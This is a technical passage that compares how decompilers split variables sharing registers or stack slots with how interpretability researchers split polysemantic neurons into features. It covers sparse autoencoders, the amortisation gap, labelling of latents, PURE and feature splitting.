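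Calls to library functions raise the same question, even though their descriptions are public. A description gives the types of the arguments and may indicate that the function doesn't change the data at an address. Otherwise a decompiler has to assume that the function may read the slot, write to it, or both. For example, the function that sets up a new string object always overwrites the object's memory, so a call to it begins a new live range, but its description doesn't include this. Van Emmerik suggests that it may be worth decompiling at least part of a library function to find out how it uses the slot.

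Escape analysis is also much harder on machine code than on source code. In C, a programmer takes the address of a variable `foo` by writing `&foo`. In machine code, `foo` might be at `esp - 12`. An instruction that computes `esp - 12` may be taking the address of `foo`, or it may be a step in computing the address of the variable at `esp - 4`. Other code may reach `foo` by computing `esp - 24` and adding 12, which is likely if `foo` is part of a structure that begins at `esp - 24`. Van Emmerik left escape analysis for future work. Mycroft reports a related difficulty, that machine code doesn't show where a stack variable ends. An eight-byte structure with an integer next to it looks just like a twelve-byte structure.

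Van Emmerik names range analysis and alias analysis as among the most promising areas for further research. Range analysis works out which values a location can hold at a given point in the program. Value-set analysis does this for machine code, tracking both numbers and addresses.

Suppose a function has a four-byte slot at `esp - 16` and also writes four-byte values to `esp - 24 + 4 * k`. If the analysis shows that `k` is always 0 or 1, these writes reach only the eight bytes below the slot, and the decompiler can split the slot safely. If `k` might be 2, a write might overwrite the slot, so the decompiler has to keep it whole. Overestimating the range of `k` therefore makes the output harder to read, while underestimating it can make the output wrong.

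### Packed values and values with two roles

Numbering the writes to a location separates variables that use it at different times. It helps less when the location holds two values at once, such as the 3 in `al` and the 5 in `ah`. If the decompiler treats `eax` as a single register, a write to `al` seems to destroy the value in `ah`. If it treats `al`, `ah`, `ax` and `eax` as unrelated registers, it misses that a read of `ax` depends on an earlier write to `al`.

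Trent Waddington, who worked with Van Emmerik on the open-source decompiler Boomerang, suggested treating them as separate registers and adding assignments that record the overlap. After every write to `al`, the decompiler adds two lines:

```
ax  = (ax & 0xFF00) | al
eax = (eax & 0xFFFFFF00) | al
```

When a program writes to `al`, the decompiler adds a line that updates `ax` by keeping its upper byte and replacing the lower one, and a second line that updates `eax` in the same way. If the program uses `al` and `ah` as independent variables, nothing reads `ax` or `eax`. The decompiler then deletes the added lines as dead code, leaving two variables that the analyst can name separately. If the program does read `ax`, the line that builds it stays, and the analyst can see that the program combines the two bytes.

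This works because x86 has separate names for the two bytes. Programs also pack small fields into one word with shifts and masks, and C lets programmers declare structure fields that share a word. The standard analyses treat a change to one such field as a change to the whole word, and Van Emmerik left this problem open too. Splitting by writes cannot work for the XOR-linked list, because one write stores the XOR of two addresses.

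When one value serves two variables, the decompiler has to separate its reads. In the call from Noonan and colleagues that passes zero as both a number and an address, `eax` has one write and two reads, so SSA form gives it one version with two conflicting uses. Expression propagation solves this case by copying the zero into each argument. Van Emmerik and Mycroft both type each constant separately, so one zero can be a number and the other a null pointer.

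`get_T`, which returns either the null from `get_S` or the result of `S2T`, is more difficult. A phi-function at the exit joins the two:

```
v1 = get_S()
if v1 == 0, go to exit
v2 = S2T(v1)
exit:  v3 = phi(v1, v2)
return v3
```

Grouping by phi-functions puts all three versions in one variable, although `v1` and `v2` are addresses of different kinds of object. In this case the grouping rule itself creates the sharing. Since `v1` is always zero when the program jumps to the exit, the decompiler can replace it with 0 inside the phi-function. This removes the link, and the address from `get_S` gets its own variable. The replacement requires an additional analysis because SSA form doesn't record what a test has established.

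### Splitting by hand

When the automatic steps fail to separate two variables, the analyst can sometimes separate them with a command. The main decompilers offer different commands for different kinds of location.

In Hex-Rays, the command for this is Split variable (Shift+S). According to the current documentation, *hx_SplitVar*, it is for stack slots that the decompiler has to treat as aliased. The decompiler can usually separate the uses of other stack variables itself, but it creates only one variable for an aliased slot because it cannot prove that the slot's purpose changes. An analyst who can see the change in the code marks where it happens, and the decompiler uses a new variable from there to the end of the function or to the next split of the same slot.

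If the compiler had put `len`, `i` and `err` in a single aliased stack slot instead of `r2`, the analyst would split the variable at `i = 0` on line 5 and again at the call to `transmit` on line 10, producing three variables that can each be renamed. In *Igor's Tip of the Week #176*, Hex-Rays shows that a variable created by splitting keeps its stack location in the declaration, with the comment `SPLIT` beside it.

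Where the analyst splits matters, because the decompiler doesn't check the result and a wrong split makes the output incorrect. At the chosen statement, the command replaces only writes. This suits a call such as `func(var, &var)`, where the function receives the old value and an address at which to store a new one. But splitting at `i = i + 1` on line 8 would be wrong, because the statement would read the old variable and write the new one. Hex-Rays also warns that in a loop the command may replace uses that come before the split, so line 7 might read the new variable on the first iteration, before anything has set it. Splitting at the start of a live range, outside the loop, is safer. The Unsplit variable command removes a bad split.

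The command works only on aliasable stack variables, so it can't split register variables. A 2021 forum question, *Split variable in IDA pesudo code*, concerned a variable that holds a price and later a tax. The answer recommended the command under its older name, Force new variable, but the asker couldn't find it in the menu, possibly because of this restriction.

On a processor with 32-bit registers, a program handles a 64-bit number in two halves, so the Hex-Rays decompiler looks for such pairs and prints each as one variable. *Igor's Tip of the Week #69* notes that it sometimes joins two unrelated 32-bit variables. A separate command, Split expression, breaks an assignment to the pair into one for the low half and one for the high half. According to *hx_SplitExpr*, the analyst may then have to set the types of the new variables before the listing looks right.

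Sometimes the mistake lies outside the expression. Hex-Rays describes a case in which the decompiler assumed that a function returned a 64-bit number, probably because the code used `eax` and `edx`, a common pair for such numbers. The decompiler therefore created a 64-bit stack variable, although the code used the two halves separately. One remedy is to correct the function's declaration so that it returns a 32-bit integer. Binary Ninja, another commercial reverse-engineering tool, represents such pairs with an operation called `HLIL_SPLIT`, which its documentation describes as a high and a low variable that the program uses as a single expression.

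Ghidra's command is Split Out As New Variable, described in *Decompiler Window*, the help for version 10.2. Ghidra builds variables by merging SSA versions, but only if the stretches of code where they hold their values do not overlap. Comments in its source code, in a copy on Code Maven, distinguish forced merges, which have to happen, from speculative merges, which only reduce the number of variables. The command can undo speculative merges and is unavailable for a variable that has none. The help does not restrict it to stack slots, unlike the Hex-Rays command. It suits `send_block`, where `len`, `i` and `err` never overlap and no phi-function connects them.

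In Ghidra, it is better to split a variable before renaming it, because the piece the analyst selects keeps the original variable's name and the remaining pieces get a new one. If the analyst has already renamed the merged variable `len` and then splits it at the call to `transmit`, the error code will still be called `len` and the real length will have a placeholder name. Analysts who rename first should check both names after splitting.

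When a slot has to stay a `union`, Ghidra's decompiler chooses which field each read or write refers to, and the analyst can override that choice at a single access with the Force Field command. In Van Emmerik's slot, the analyst could mark the first write as the integer, the second as the function pointer and the third as the letter. The chosen field's type may also spread to other variables in the function, which can change the rest of the output considerably.

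## Splitting neurons into features

A decompiler separates `len`, `i` and `err`, which share `r2`, by numbering the writes to `r2` and following each write to the reads it can reach. This procedure cannot split a neuron in a neural network. Written out as a program, the network is already in SSA form, because it computes each neuron once per input and the same instructions in the next layer always read the result. Each neuron therefore has only one version. If a neuron responds to both cats and cars, the data flow is the same for both, so it cannot be used to separate them.

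The closest case in compiled code to a polysemantic neuron is the XOR-linked list, where a single write stores two addresses and the program needs one of them to work out the other. To separate the features in a neuron, researchers use the activations of the other neurons in the layer along with an assumption about the features, usually that only a few are active on any one input.

### The sparsest code

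The triangle of three features in two hidden units shows how much this assumption matters. Feature A has the direction (1, 0), B has (−0.5, 0.87) and C has (−0.5, −0.87). With A and B both on at strength 1, the hidden units are 0.5 and 0.87, and reading each feature directly gave only 0.5 for both A and B. Suppose we know the three directions and want the true strengths. Researchers call a list of strengths, one for each feature, a code.

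The three directions add up to zero, so adding the same amount to every strength leaves the hidden units unchanged. Any code of the form (1 + t, 1 + t, t), such as (1, 1, 0), (2, 2, 1) or (0, 0, −1), produces 0.5 and 0.87, so the hidden units alone can't show which code is right. If strengths can't be negative, t must be zero or more, which rules out (0, 0, −1). If as few features as possible are also on, t must be zero, because any larger value turns C on. That leaves (1, 1, 0), which is the right answer.

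The direct readings, (0.5, 0.5, 0), don't reproduce the hidden units' values. Multiplying each direction by its reading and adding the results gives 0.25 and 0.43, half the actual values.

When an input has at most two features on, we can compute the sparsest code by subtracting the smallest of the three readings from each of them and multiplying the results by two thirds. With A and B both at 1, the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1. Subtracting −1 from each gives 1.5, 1.5 and 0, so the code is (1, 1, 0). This calculation also recovers weak features. With A at 1 and B at 0.4, the direct reading missed B, but the readings 0.8, −0.1 and −0.7 give the code (1, 0.4, 0).

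If the assumption is false, the calculation returns a wrong answer without any sign of error. For example, when the three features are on at strengths 3, 2 and 1, it returns (2, 1, 0), which reproduces the hidden units exactly.

In a real network, researchers don't know the directions either, and they use sparsity to find those too. Suppose someone proposes the three opposite directions, −A, −B and −C. An input with only A on needs two of them, because −B and −C add up to A, while an input with A and B on needs only −C. With the true directions, a single feature needs one direction and a pair needs two. If each feature is on with probability p, independently of the others, single features are more common than pairs when p is below one half, so the true directions give the sparser codes. When p is above one half, the opposite directions give the sparser codes, and a researcher looking for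 the sparsest description would find a direction for "A and B together" and none for A.

There is some reason to trust the assumption that features are sparse for features in superposition, where it matters most. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) points out that superposition only helps when features are sparse, so the features in superposition should be sparse. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026) treats sparsity as a hypothesis that researchers added to the older idea that features are directions. The evidence for this hypothesis is that activations compress better into a few directions chosen for sparsity than into random ones. That shows a good statistical fit, but it doesn't guarantee that a direction means anything to a person.

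### The sparse autoencoder

Finding directions and sparse codes together is an established problem called sparse dictionary learning. Even with the directions known, no fast method is known for finding the sparsest code exactly when there are many features. Researchers therefore mostly use a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns both the directions and a quick way to compute the codes. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, described one that they trained at Anthropic on the activations of a small language model with a single layer of 512 neurons. It works as follows, where `x` is the list of 512 activations for one token:

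```
f    = ReLU(E(x − b) + c)
x'   = D f + b
loss = |x − x'|² + λ(f1 + f2 + ... + fm)
```

The first line is the encoder. It subtracts a fixed list of numbers `b` from the activations, multiplies by a table of weights `E`, adds a bias `c` and applies a ReLU. The result is the code `f`, and each of its m entries is the activation of one latent. There are usually many more latents than neurons.

The second line is the decoder. The table `D` contains one direction for each latent. The decoder multiplies each direction by its latent's activation, sums the results and adds `b` back. The output `x'` is a reconstruction of the original activations.

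The third line is the loss, the number that training minimizes. Its first part is the squared distance between the activations and their reconstruction. Its second part, the sparsity penalty, is the sum of the latents' activations multiplied by a constant λ that the researcher chooses. A larger λ makes fewer latents active and the reconstruction worse. Each direction in `D` has to be one unit long. Otherwise, training could lower the penalty by shrinking the latents' activations and lengthening the directions to match, without making fewer latents active.

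The table applies this loss to the triangle with A and B on, where λ is 0.1 and `D` contains the three true directions.

| Code | Reconstruction | Squared error | Sum of strengths | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5, 0), the direct readings | 0.25, 0.43 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.35 |
| (2, 2, 1) | 0.5, 0.87 | 0 | 5 | 0.50 |
| (1, 1, 0), the true code | 0.5, 0.87 | 0 | 2 | 0.20 |
| (0.9, 0.9, 0) | 0.45, 0.78 | 0.01 | 1.8 | 0.19 |

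The reconstruction error rules out the direct readings, and the penalty rules out (2, 2, 1). But the code with the lowest loss is slightly weaker than the true one, because shrinking the true code a little lowers the penalty more than it raises the error. O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024) list several remedies for this shrinkage in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*. One is the top-k autoencoder, which keeps the k largest latents and sets the rest to zero, so it needs no penalty. The researcher chooses k, the number of active latents, instead of λ.

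Bricken and colleagues trained autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 latents on activations from 8 billion tokens. They mostly studied one with 4,096 latents, eight times the number of neurons. Some latents stop firing during training, so the researchers periodically reset these to fit the inputs that the autoencoder reconstructed worst. Even so, 168 of the 4,096 never fired on 100 million test tokens. *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes that the outcome of training also depends on the starting weights and the strength of the sparsity setting.

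Once training ends, the researcher runs text through both networks and records which tokens activate each latent. In Bricken and colleagues' model, one latent activated mainly on Arabic script, which made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens that activated the latent. Arabic script made up 25% of the tokens at the latent's weakest activations and 98% at its strongest.

A search of the neurons would have missed the Arabic latent. Only one neuron had any Arabic among its 20 strongest examples, and only one of those examples was Arabic. The neuron that most resembled the latent responded to a mixture of non-English languages. In the latent's direction, 27 neurons had weights of at least 0.1 in magnitude, and the three largest in magnitude were all negative. In a commentary published with the study, interpretability researcher Neel Nanda reports training an autoencoder on a similar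 model and finding that about 92% of its directions were spread over more than ten neurons.

Unlike a decompiler's split, which preserves the program's behaviour, an autoencoder's split changes the model's behaviour. When Bricken and colleagues replaced the neurons' activations with the reconstruction, the layer kept 79% of its contribution to the model's predictions. With 131,072 latents, it kept 94.5%. The rest is in the reconstruction error, which has no latents to label.

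### What a single encoding layer cannot compute

The true code has almost the lowest loss in the table, but the encoder also has to be able to compute it. In the triangle, it can't. The latent for A has one weight for each hidden unit. Let wA be the sum that these weights give when only A is on, and define wB and wC in the same way. The three directions add up to zero, so wA + wB + wC = 0. The latent adds its bias to the sum and applies the ReLU. For A to read correctly at strength 1, four conditions must hold:

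| Features on | Value before the ReLU | Value it needs |
|---|---|---|
| A | wA + bias | 1 |
| A and B | wA + wB + bias | 1 |
| A and C | wA + wC + bias | 1 |
| B | wB + bias | 0 or less |

The first two rows can both hold only if wB is zero, and the first and third only if wC is zero. Then wA must also be zero, so the first row makes the bias 1. The latent is therefore 1 for every input, but the last row requires 0 or less. No choice of weights and bias gives the right result for both each feature alone and every pair.

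The top-k step doesn't help. Each latent it keeps is still a weighted sum plus a bias, so the first three rows again set all the weights to zero and the bias to 1. All three latents then tie on every input, so with k = 2 the encoder keeps two even when only one feature is on.

Training can only find a compromise. The table compares three single-layer encoders with the calculation that subtracts the smallest reading.

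| Encoder | Only A on | A and B on | Nothing on |
|---|---|---|---|
| The direct reading | 1, 0, 0 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| ⅔ of the reading, plus ⅓ | 1, 0, 0 | 0.67, 0.67, 0 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 |
| ⅔ of the reading, plus ⅔ | 1.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 1, 1, 0 | 0.67, 0.67, 0.67 |
| ⅔ of (the reading minus the smallest reading) | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The third encoder reconstructs all three inputs perfectly, because equal amounts of A, B and C cancel out. A researcher who checked only the reconstruction would miss that the latents for B and C are active on inputs that have neither feature. The last encoder is right every time, but it needs more than one layer, because it has to compare the latents' readings before adjusting each latent for the others.

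O'Neill and colleagues prove the same result for any number of features, provided that at least two can be on together and the layer has fewer dimensions than features. Like the argument above, their proof compares single features with pairs. Encoding all of these correctly would take as many dimensions as there are features. The proof leaves out biases, but they state that the result also holds with them. They call the difference between the encoder's codes and the best possible ones the amortisation gap. "Amortised" means that the encoder learns one quick rule for all inputs instead of searching for the best code each time.

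The proof shows that some codes are wrong, but not how many. If the features in the triangle are rare, two of them will seldom be active together, and the gap hardly matters. But language models activate many features at once. An autoencoder that O'Neill and colleagues trained on GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019, had about 36 latents active per token on average.

One experiment used artificial data with 16 features in 8 dimensions, three of them active at a time. Among encoders trained directly on the correct codes, one with a wide extra layer reached a correlation with the true feature strengths about 0.1 higher than the standard encoder's. When the methods had to learn both the feature directions and the codes, an iterative search for each input did over 10% better than the rest. In a larger test, with 1,000 features in 200 dimensions, the extra layer's advantage was slightly greater.

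Bricken and colleagues had decided against stronger methods, partly because they worried that such methods would be "too strong". The next layer of a language model reads features with weights and a simple function much like those in the encoder, so an elaborate search might recover features that are present in the activations but that the model can't use. O'Neill and colleagues answer that a model builds its activations over many layers, so a single encoding layer is too restrictive a standard. The two groups disagree about what a feature is. A better encoder finds more features if a feature is anything the activations contain, but if a feature has to be something the network uses, we also need to check that the next layers respond to it.

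### Labels for latents and labels for neurons

Researchers label latents and test the labels much as they do for neurons. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) describes one version, in which a language model writes the label and then predicts which new pieces of text will activate the latent. The score is the share of correct predictions.

In the first of three comparisons between latents and neurons, Bricken and colleagues had one researcher score them without knowing which were which. He rated 412 samples of activations from 162 latents and neurons. To avoid relying on the strongest examples, the team divided each activation range into 11 equal bands and sampled from all of them. The score, out of 14, combined his confidence in the label, how well it fitted the inputs and the effects on the output, and how specific it was. The median score was 12 for latents and 0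 for neurons, where 0 meant that he couldn't form a hypothesis.

In the second test, Claude, Anthropic's language model, wrote labels and used them to predict activations on new text, and it did significantly better for latents than for neurons. In the third, Claude used the same labels to judge which words a latent or neuron would make more likely to come next. It was right 74% of the time for latents and 58% for neurons, while guessing would give 50%. The third test is the strongest because the autoencoder's training did not use those effects.

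A control experiment shows why the second test is weaker. The researchers randomly shuffled the language model's weights, so that it no longer did anything useful, and trained another autoencoder on its activations. These latents had a higher median score for predicting activations than those from the original model. Many of them fired on only one token, which makes them easy to label. On the third test, they did no better than guessing. An accurate label for a latent's inputs can therefore describe a pattern in the text rather than anything the network learned.

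Latents also fire rarely, so a label that is slightly too broad can apply mostly to tokens that don't activate the latent. Suppose a latent fires on one token in 10,000, and its label covers all of these but also, wrongly, one token in 1,000. Only 9% of the tokens the label covers would activate the latent. When Bricken and colleagues weighted the test examples by how often they occur in real text, many latents scored close to zero, while neurons' scores changed less.

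Latents have kept their advantage over neurons in larger models. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), a report on Anthropic's 2024 work with its model Claude 3 Sonnet, compared 100 random latents with 100 random neurons, using Claude 3 Opus to label them. The labels for latents predicted activations significantly better, and the latents were significantly more specific. The researchers also read through 50 of each and found that the neurons typically fired in several unrelated contexts.

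Later results depend more on the method. O'Neill and colleagues had GPT-4o label 500 latents from each of three autoencoders for GPT-2 Small. They scored the labels with F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both false alarms and missed activations. The median was about 0.6 for the standard encoder and 0.83 for one with an extra layer. The third autoencoder, which used an iterative search, also scored about 0.6, but they had not tuned it well. More powerful encoders therefore do not necessarily produce latents that are harder to understand. They could not explain why the extra layer helped so much.

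*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (October 2026) reported that learned features still score higher than individual neurons on standard tests of interpretability. It also found that many features learned by transcoders, which are closely related to sparse autoencoders, "are neurons in disguise", as its subtitle puts it. In these cases, splitting the layer into features just recovers an existing neuron.

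In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) question whether neurons are as bad a unit as researchers assumed. They looked for the smallest group of neurons or latents that let Llama 3.1 8B choose the right verb form, such as "The parents are" rather than "The parents is". They fixed everything outside the group at its average activation and checked whether the model still preferred the right verb. About 200 neurons were nearly enough, which is roughly the number of latents needed.

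Earlier comparisons measured neurons after the layer mixes their activations together for output, where the groups had to be about 100 times larger. This is evidence about which units a behaviour depends on, but it doesn't show that the 200 neurons are easy to label, because a neuron can be essential to verb agreement and also respond to unrelated text.

Another way to avoid splitting is to train the network so that few neurons are active at once. Bricken and colleagues tried this and gave it up, because neurons stayed polysemantic even when they typically fired alone. They explain this with a toy model that has a single on-or-off neuron and four features, which never occur together and each call for a different next word. If the neuron fires for the first feature alone, the model predicts that word perfectly but can only pick at random among the other three, for an average loss of ¾ × ln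 3, or about 0.82. If it fires for two features, the model always picks at random between two words, for a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69, so the polysemantic neuron gives better predictions.

*Sparse Transformer* (2026) nevertheless reports a large improvement from such training. A language model's labels for 100 neurons in the sparse network predicted activations with 86.6% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. That is 43% higher than for an ordinary network that predicts text equally well, so the ordinary network scored about 61%. The researchers also examined 20 random neurons and found a specific concept for each, such as planning verbs or loud sounds. This result and that of Bricken and colleagues can both be right, because Bricken and colleagues asked whether such training removes polysemanticity altogether, while the 86.6% is an average over a sample of neurons.

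All of these scores assume that a latent's meaning fits into a short label. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) questions this and proposes calling a latent interpretable if a person can tell which inputs will activate it, even if they can't explain why. That may be a better test of the split, but anyone who needs a name for the latent will still have to put its meaning into words.

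Labels based on inputs can also mistake something that tends to accompany a feature for the feature itself. *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026) therefore labels a latent in an image network by increasing its activation and having a language model describe the result, rather than by collecting the images that activate it most.

### Splitting one neuron by what drives it

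A sparse autoencoder replaces all the neurons in a layer with a new set of latents. Another approach keeps the neuron and traces where each of its activations came from. This is the closest that work on networks gets to splitting live ranges, where the decompiler traces a value to the write that supplied it.

Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues (2024), in *PURE*, assume that each feature of a polysemantic neuron has its own circuit, a group of connected neurons in earlier layers that produces it. They look for these circuits one layer down. Take an invented neuron that adds up the activations of four neurons in the layer below, each with a weight of 1:

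| Photograph | Whiskers | Ears | Wheels | Headlights | The neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A cat | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| A car | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 |
| A cat sitting on a car | 2 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 6 |

The neuron's activation is 3 for both the cat and the car, but the contributions from lower neurons can distinguish them. To calculate a contribution, PURE multiplies a lower neuron's activation by how much the upper neuron's activation would change per unit change in it. It lists the contributions for each of the 100 images that activate the upper neuron most, then groups similar lists using k-means, a standard method for sorting items into a fixed number of groups. The centre of each group becomes a "virtual neuron". For a new image, PURE calculates the contributions and assigns the image to the nearest centre.

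The researchers applied this to three image networks of the ResNet family. They split one neuron into features for lipstick and boars, and another into features for hairy dogs and mazes. To check the groups, they cropped each image to the part that mattered to the neuron and used CLIP, a separate model, to measure how similar the crops looked. Crops were more alike within groups, and less alike across groups, than when the researchers grouped the images by the layer's activations.

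They trace the difference to what else is in the photographs. One neuron responded to vegetation on the horizon, and the images that activated it might also contain an aeroplane or a boat. Those objects change the activations of the whole layer but contribute little to this neuron.

PURE uses only a neuron's strongest examples, so it would fail on the invented neuron described earlier, whose 100 strongest examples are all chemical formulas. It would divide these into two groups and never find the team names. Sampling from the whole activation range would avoid this.

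With k-means, a person also has to choose the number of groups, whereas phi-functions determine how many variables a register held. The researchers tried two to five groups. K-means will split a neuron even if it has only one feature, and the researchers found some neurons like this, including one that responded to coral.

The third weakness is that each image goes into only one group. A register holds one variable at a time, so every read belongs to one live range, but a photograph can contain both a cat and a car. In the table, the last photograph is slightly nearer to the cat than to the car, so PURE would label its activation of 6 as "cat", although half of that activation comes from the car. In a sparse autoencoder, latents for both features can be active at once, each with its own strength.

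Dreyer and colleagues acknowledge that similarity as measured by CLIP may not match human judgement, and suggest tests with people and with networks whose features are known. They also suggest tracing circuits through more than one layer.

### Splitting steps and weights

Sparse autoencoders and PURE split what a neuron holds, which in program terms means separating variables. Two related methods split the operations that act on those variables.

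A transcoder replaces a whole layer of neurons with a wider one in which few latents are active at a time. It receives the layer's input and has to reproduce the layer's output, whereas an autoencoder reproduces the same activations it receives. Each latent is therefore a small step of the computation. One set of weights determines when it fires and another determines what it then adds to the output, so a researcher can use both to label it. But the transcoder only approximates the layer, so it may reach a similar output by steps the network doesn't take.

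Parameter decomposition splits a network's weights into a sum of simpler parts, chosen so that the network needs only a few of them for any one input. For example, the neuron for cats and cars might connect to a neuron for whiskers and wheels through one large weight. An autoencoder would give cats and cars separate latents, whereas parameter decomposition would aim to divide the weight into one part that links cats to whiskers and another that links cars to wheels. Both methods depend on sparsity, but parameter decomposition assumes that the network uses few parts of its mechanism on each input, rather than that each input has few features.

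## Deciding how far to split

Under-splitting leaves several variables or features in one piece, so one name has to cover them all. Over-splitting cuts one variable or feature into several pieces, which may then get several names. Someone who decompiles a program can assume that the source code had a definite list of variables, but researchers disagree about whether a network has a definite list of features.

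### Three whole numbers in one register

In Van Emmerik's n-choose-r program, the register `edx` first holds `n`, then the falling factor `num` in the loop, and finally the answer, `i`. All three have type `int`.

| Versions of `edx` | Source variable | What connects them |
|---|---|---|
| `edx0`, the value before the loop | `n` | the phi-function at the top of the loop |
| `edx1`, `edx2` | `num` | the same phi-function |
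| `edx3`, written after the loop | `i` | nothing |

The number of variables depends on the rule for splitting the register. A decompiler that keeps one variable per register prints one variable. Grouping by phi-functions gives two, because the phi-function joins `n` to `num`. The programmer wrote three. All three versions are correct here, though the decompiler would have had to declare `i` separately if it had been the address of a piece of text. A programmer who had counted `n` itself down and then reused it for the answer could have produced the same instructions.

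A decompiler that always separates live ranges of the same type prints extra declarations, which clutter its output. Van Emmerik weighs that clutter against the risk of a wrong name.

For naming, it makes sense to begin with the pieces separate, because a wrong name does more harm than clutter. A surplus variable takes up a line, and an analyst who finds that two variables deserve the same name can see both of them. An analyst looking at a merged variable has no such hint, and its wrong name can look natural, as `len` did in `send_block`.

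The compiler's optimisation settings are a weak clue to whether the programmer reused a variable. In unoptimised code, variables rarely share a stack slot, so a second live range of the same type in one slot probably means that the programmer reused a variable. In optimised code, sharing is common enough to make this inference unreliable. Van Emmerik notes that even optimising compilers may give variables separate locations when registers are not scarce.

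### One variable in several places

The same program also shows the opposite fault. `r` arrives in the register `ecx`, and the source line `if (r > n) r = n;` caps it at `n`. The compiler turned this line into branchless arithmetic that leaves the smaller of `r` and `n` in `eax`, and later code reads `r` from there.

If the compiler had kept the branch, a phi-function would have joined the old and new values of `r`. With only one path there is no phi-function, so the grouping rule splits `r` into two variables. The decompiled listing uses `param2` for the old value and `eax` for the new one. An analyst might even prefer to keep them separate and call the second one `r_capped`, which is more informative than the original name.

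Decompilers add surplus variables of their own. Van Emmerik's loop has four source variables: a counter, a numerator, a denominator and a running product. When his decompiler rebuilt expressions without any limit, it printed ten variables for them. The numerator `num` alone became three:

```
do {
    local11 = local12;
    local8  = local11 - 1;
    ...
    local12 = local8;
} while (...);
answer = ... local11 ...;
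```

An analyst can safely merge `local8` and `local12` because the program finishes with each before it writes the other. `local11` has to stay separate because the line after the loop repeats the last multiplication, using the factor from before the subtraction. If all three variables were merged, that line would use a factor that is too small by one.

Hex-Rays and Binary Ninja both have commands for merging variables. The Hex-Rays command, Map to another variable, replaces one variable with another throughout the function. Before using either command, the analyst should check that the two variables' live ranges don't overlap. Analysts often need to merge variables, given how many extra ones Dramko and colleagues found in decompiled code.

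### What changes when a dictionary grows

The code determines how many phi-function groups a register has, but the researcher chooses the number of latents in a sparse autoencoder before training, and a different number gives different pieces.

The best-known change is feature splitting, in which several narrower latents in a larger autoencoder replace one latent in a small autoencoder. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, recount an example from Bricken and colleagues involving base64, a way of writing arbitrary data as letters, digits and a few symbols. A small autoencoder had one latent for base64 text. A larger one had three, which fired respectively on letters, digits and encoded ordinary text.

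Digits in base64 text are a real category, and a network might well treat them differently from letters, whereas the three variables printed for `num` all held the same quantity. But a researcher loses the general latent, which the three narrower ones have replaced.

*A is for Absorption* (2024) measures splitting by training a simple classifier to detect a property, such as a word's first letter, from a few latents. If the classifier improves sharply when it uses two latents instead of one, the property has probably split in two. In Gemma Scope, a public collection of autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 models, this happened for L but not for N. Splitting was more frequent in autoencoders with fewer active latents.

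Larger autoencoders also find features that smaller ones miss. To distinguish this from splitting, Leask and colleagues moved latents from a larger autoencoder into a smaller one, a method they call stitching. A latent that improves the reconstruction carries information the smaller autoencoder lacked, while one that makes it worse duplicates information the smaller autoencoder already had.

Trying every combination would take too long, so the similarity of the latents' directions served as a shortcut. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. In autoencoders trained on GPT-2 Small, a latent tended to be new if its similarity to every latent in the smaller autoencoder was below 0.7. Between autoencoders with 768 and 1,536 latents, 657 of the larger one's latents met this condition.

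One of the larger autoencoder's new latents fired on the phrase "make sure", and no latent in the smaller autoencoder had a similarity to it much above 0.3. On inputs where this latent was active, the smaller autoencoder's average squared error was 3.29, compared with 2.70 elsewhere. The larger autoencoder's error rose only from 2.23 to 2.52. Some of the smaller autoencoder's error therefore came from a missing feature. Using smaller autoencoders to avoid splitting would make such gaps worse.

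### Why a compound costs less than its parts

Some latents in the larger autoencoders resembled several latents in the smaller one at once. This is the reverse of feature splitting, and the triangle of three features in two hidden units shows why it happens. Features A and B have the directions (1, 0) and (−0.5, 0.87). Suppose the autoencoder has one latent for each of the three true features and gains a fourth, AB, in the direction (0.5, 0.87). AB is the sum of A and B and has length one, as the autoencoder requires.

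| Features on | Code with the true latents | Sum | Code with AB available | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A at 1 | A 1 | 1 | A 1 | 1 |
| A at 1, B at 1 | A 1, B 1 | 2 | AB 1 | 1 |
| A at 1, B at 0.4 | A 1, B 0.4 | 1.4 | AB 0.4, A 0.6 | 1 |

Every code in the table reproduces the hidden units exactly, so their losses differ only in the sparsity penalty, which is proportional to the sum of the strengths. When both features are on at 1, the compound halves the penalty, and with the earlier constant of 0.1 the loss falls from 0.20 to 0.10. Training therefore favours a latent for "A and B together" even though the network has no such feature.

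The saving also occurs at angles other than 120 degrees. For two features at right angles, the compound needs a strength of 1.41 instead of a total of 2. The saving disappears only if the two directions are the same.

A top-k autoencoder has no such penalty, but the compound still helps in the second row because it uses one latent instead of two. In the third row, both codes use two latents, so the compound doesn't help. A compound helps a top-k autoencoder only if its parts tend to activate in a fixed proportion.

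How likely training is to use a latent for a compound depends on what else that latent could represent. Suppose each feature is on in 1% of inputs, independently, and the layer has a fifth feature whose direction is at right angles to the rest and which no latent represents. A latent for it would reduce the loss by about 0.9 on 1% of inputs. A latent for the compound would reduce it by about 0.09 on 0.01% of inputs, roughly a thousandth as much on average. But if A and B appeared together in 0.9% of inputs, the compound's latent would reduce the average loss by about a tenth as much as the missing feature's. Compounds should therefore form mainly among features that often appear together, or once most common features have a latent.

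Leask and colleagues illustrate the problem with coloured shapes. If a network represents three colours and three shapes, six latents can describe every combination, with two active each time. Nine latents, one for each combination such as "blue square", can do the same with only one active each time. A researcher looking for the feature "blue" would then find three latents, each inactive for two of the three blue shapes.

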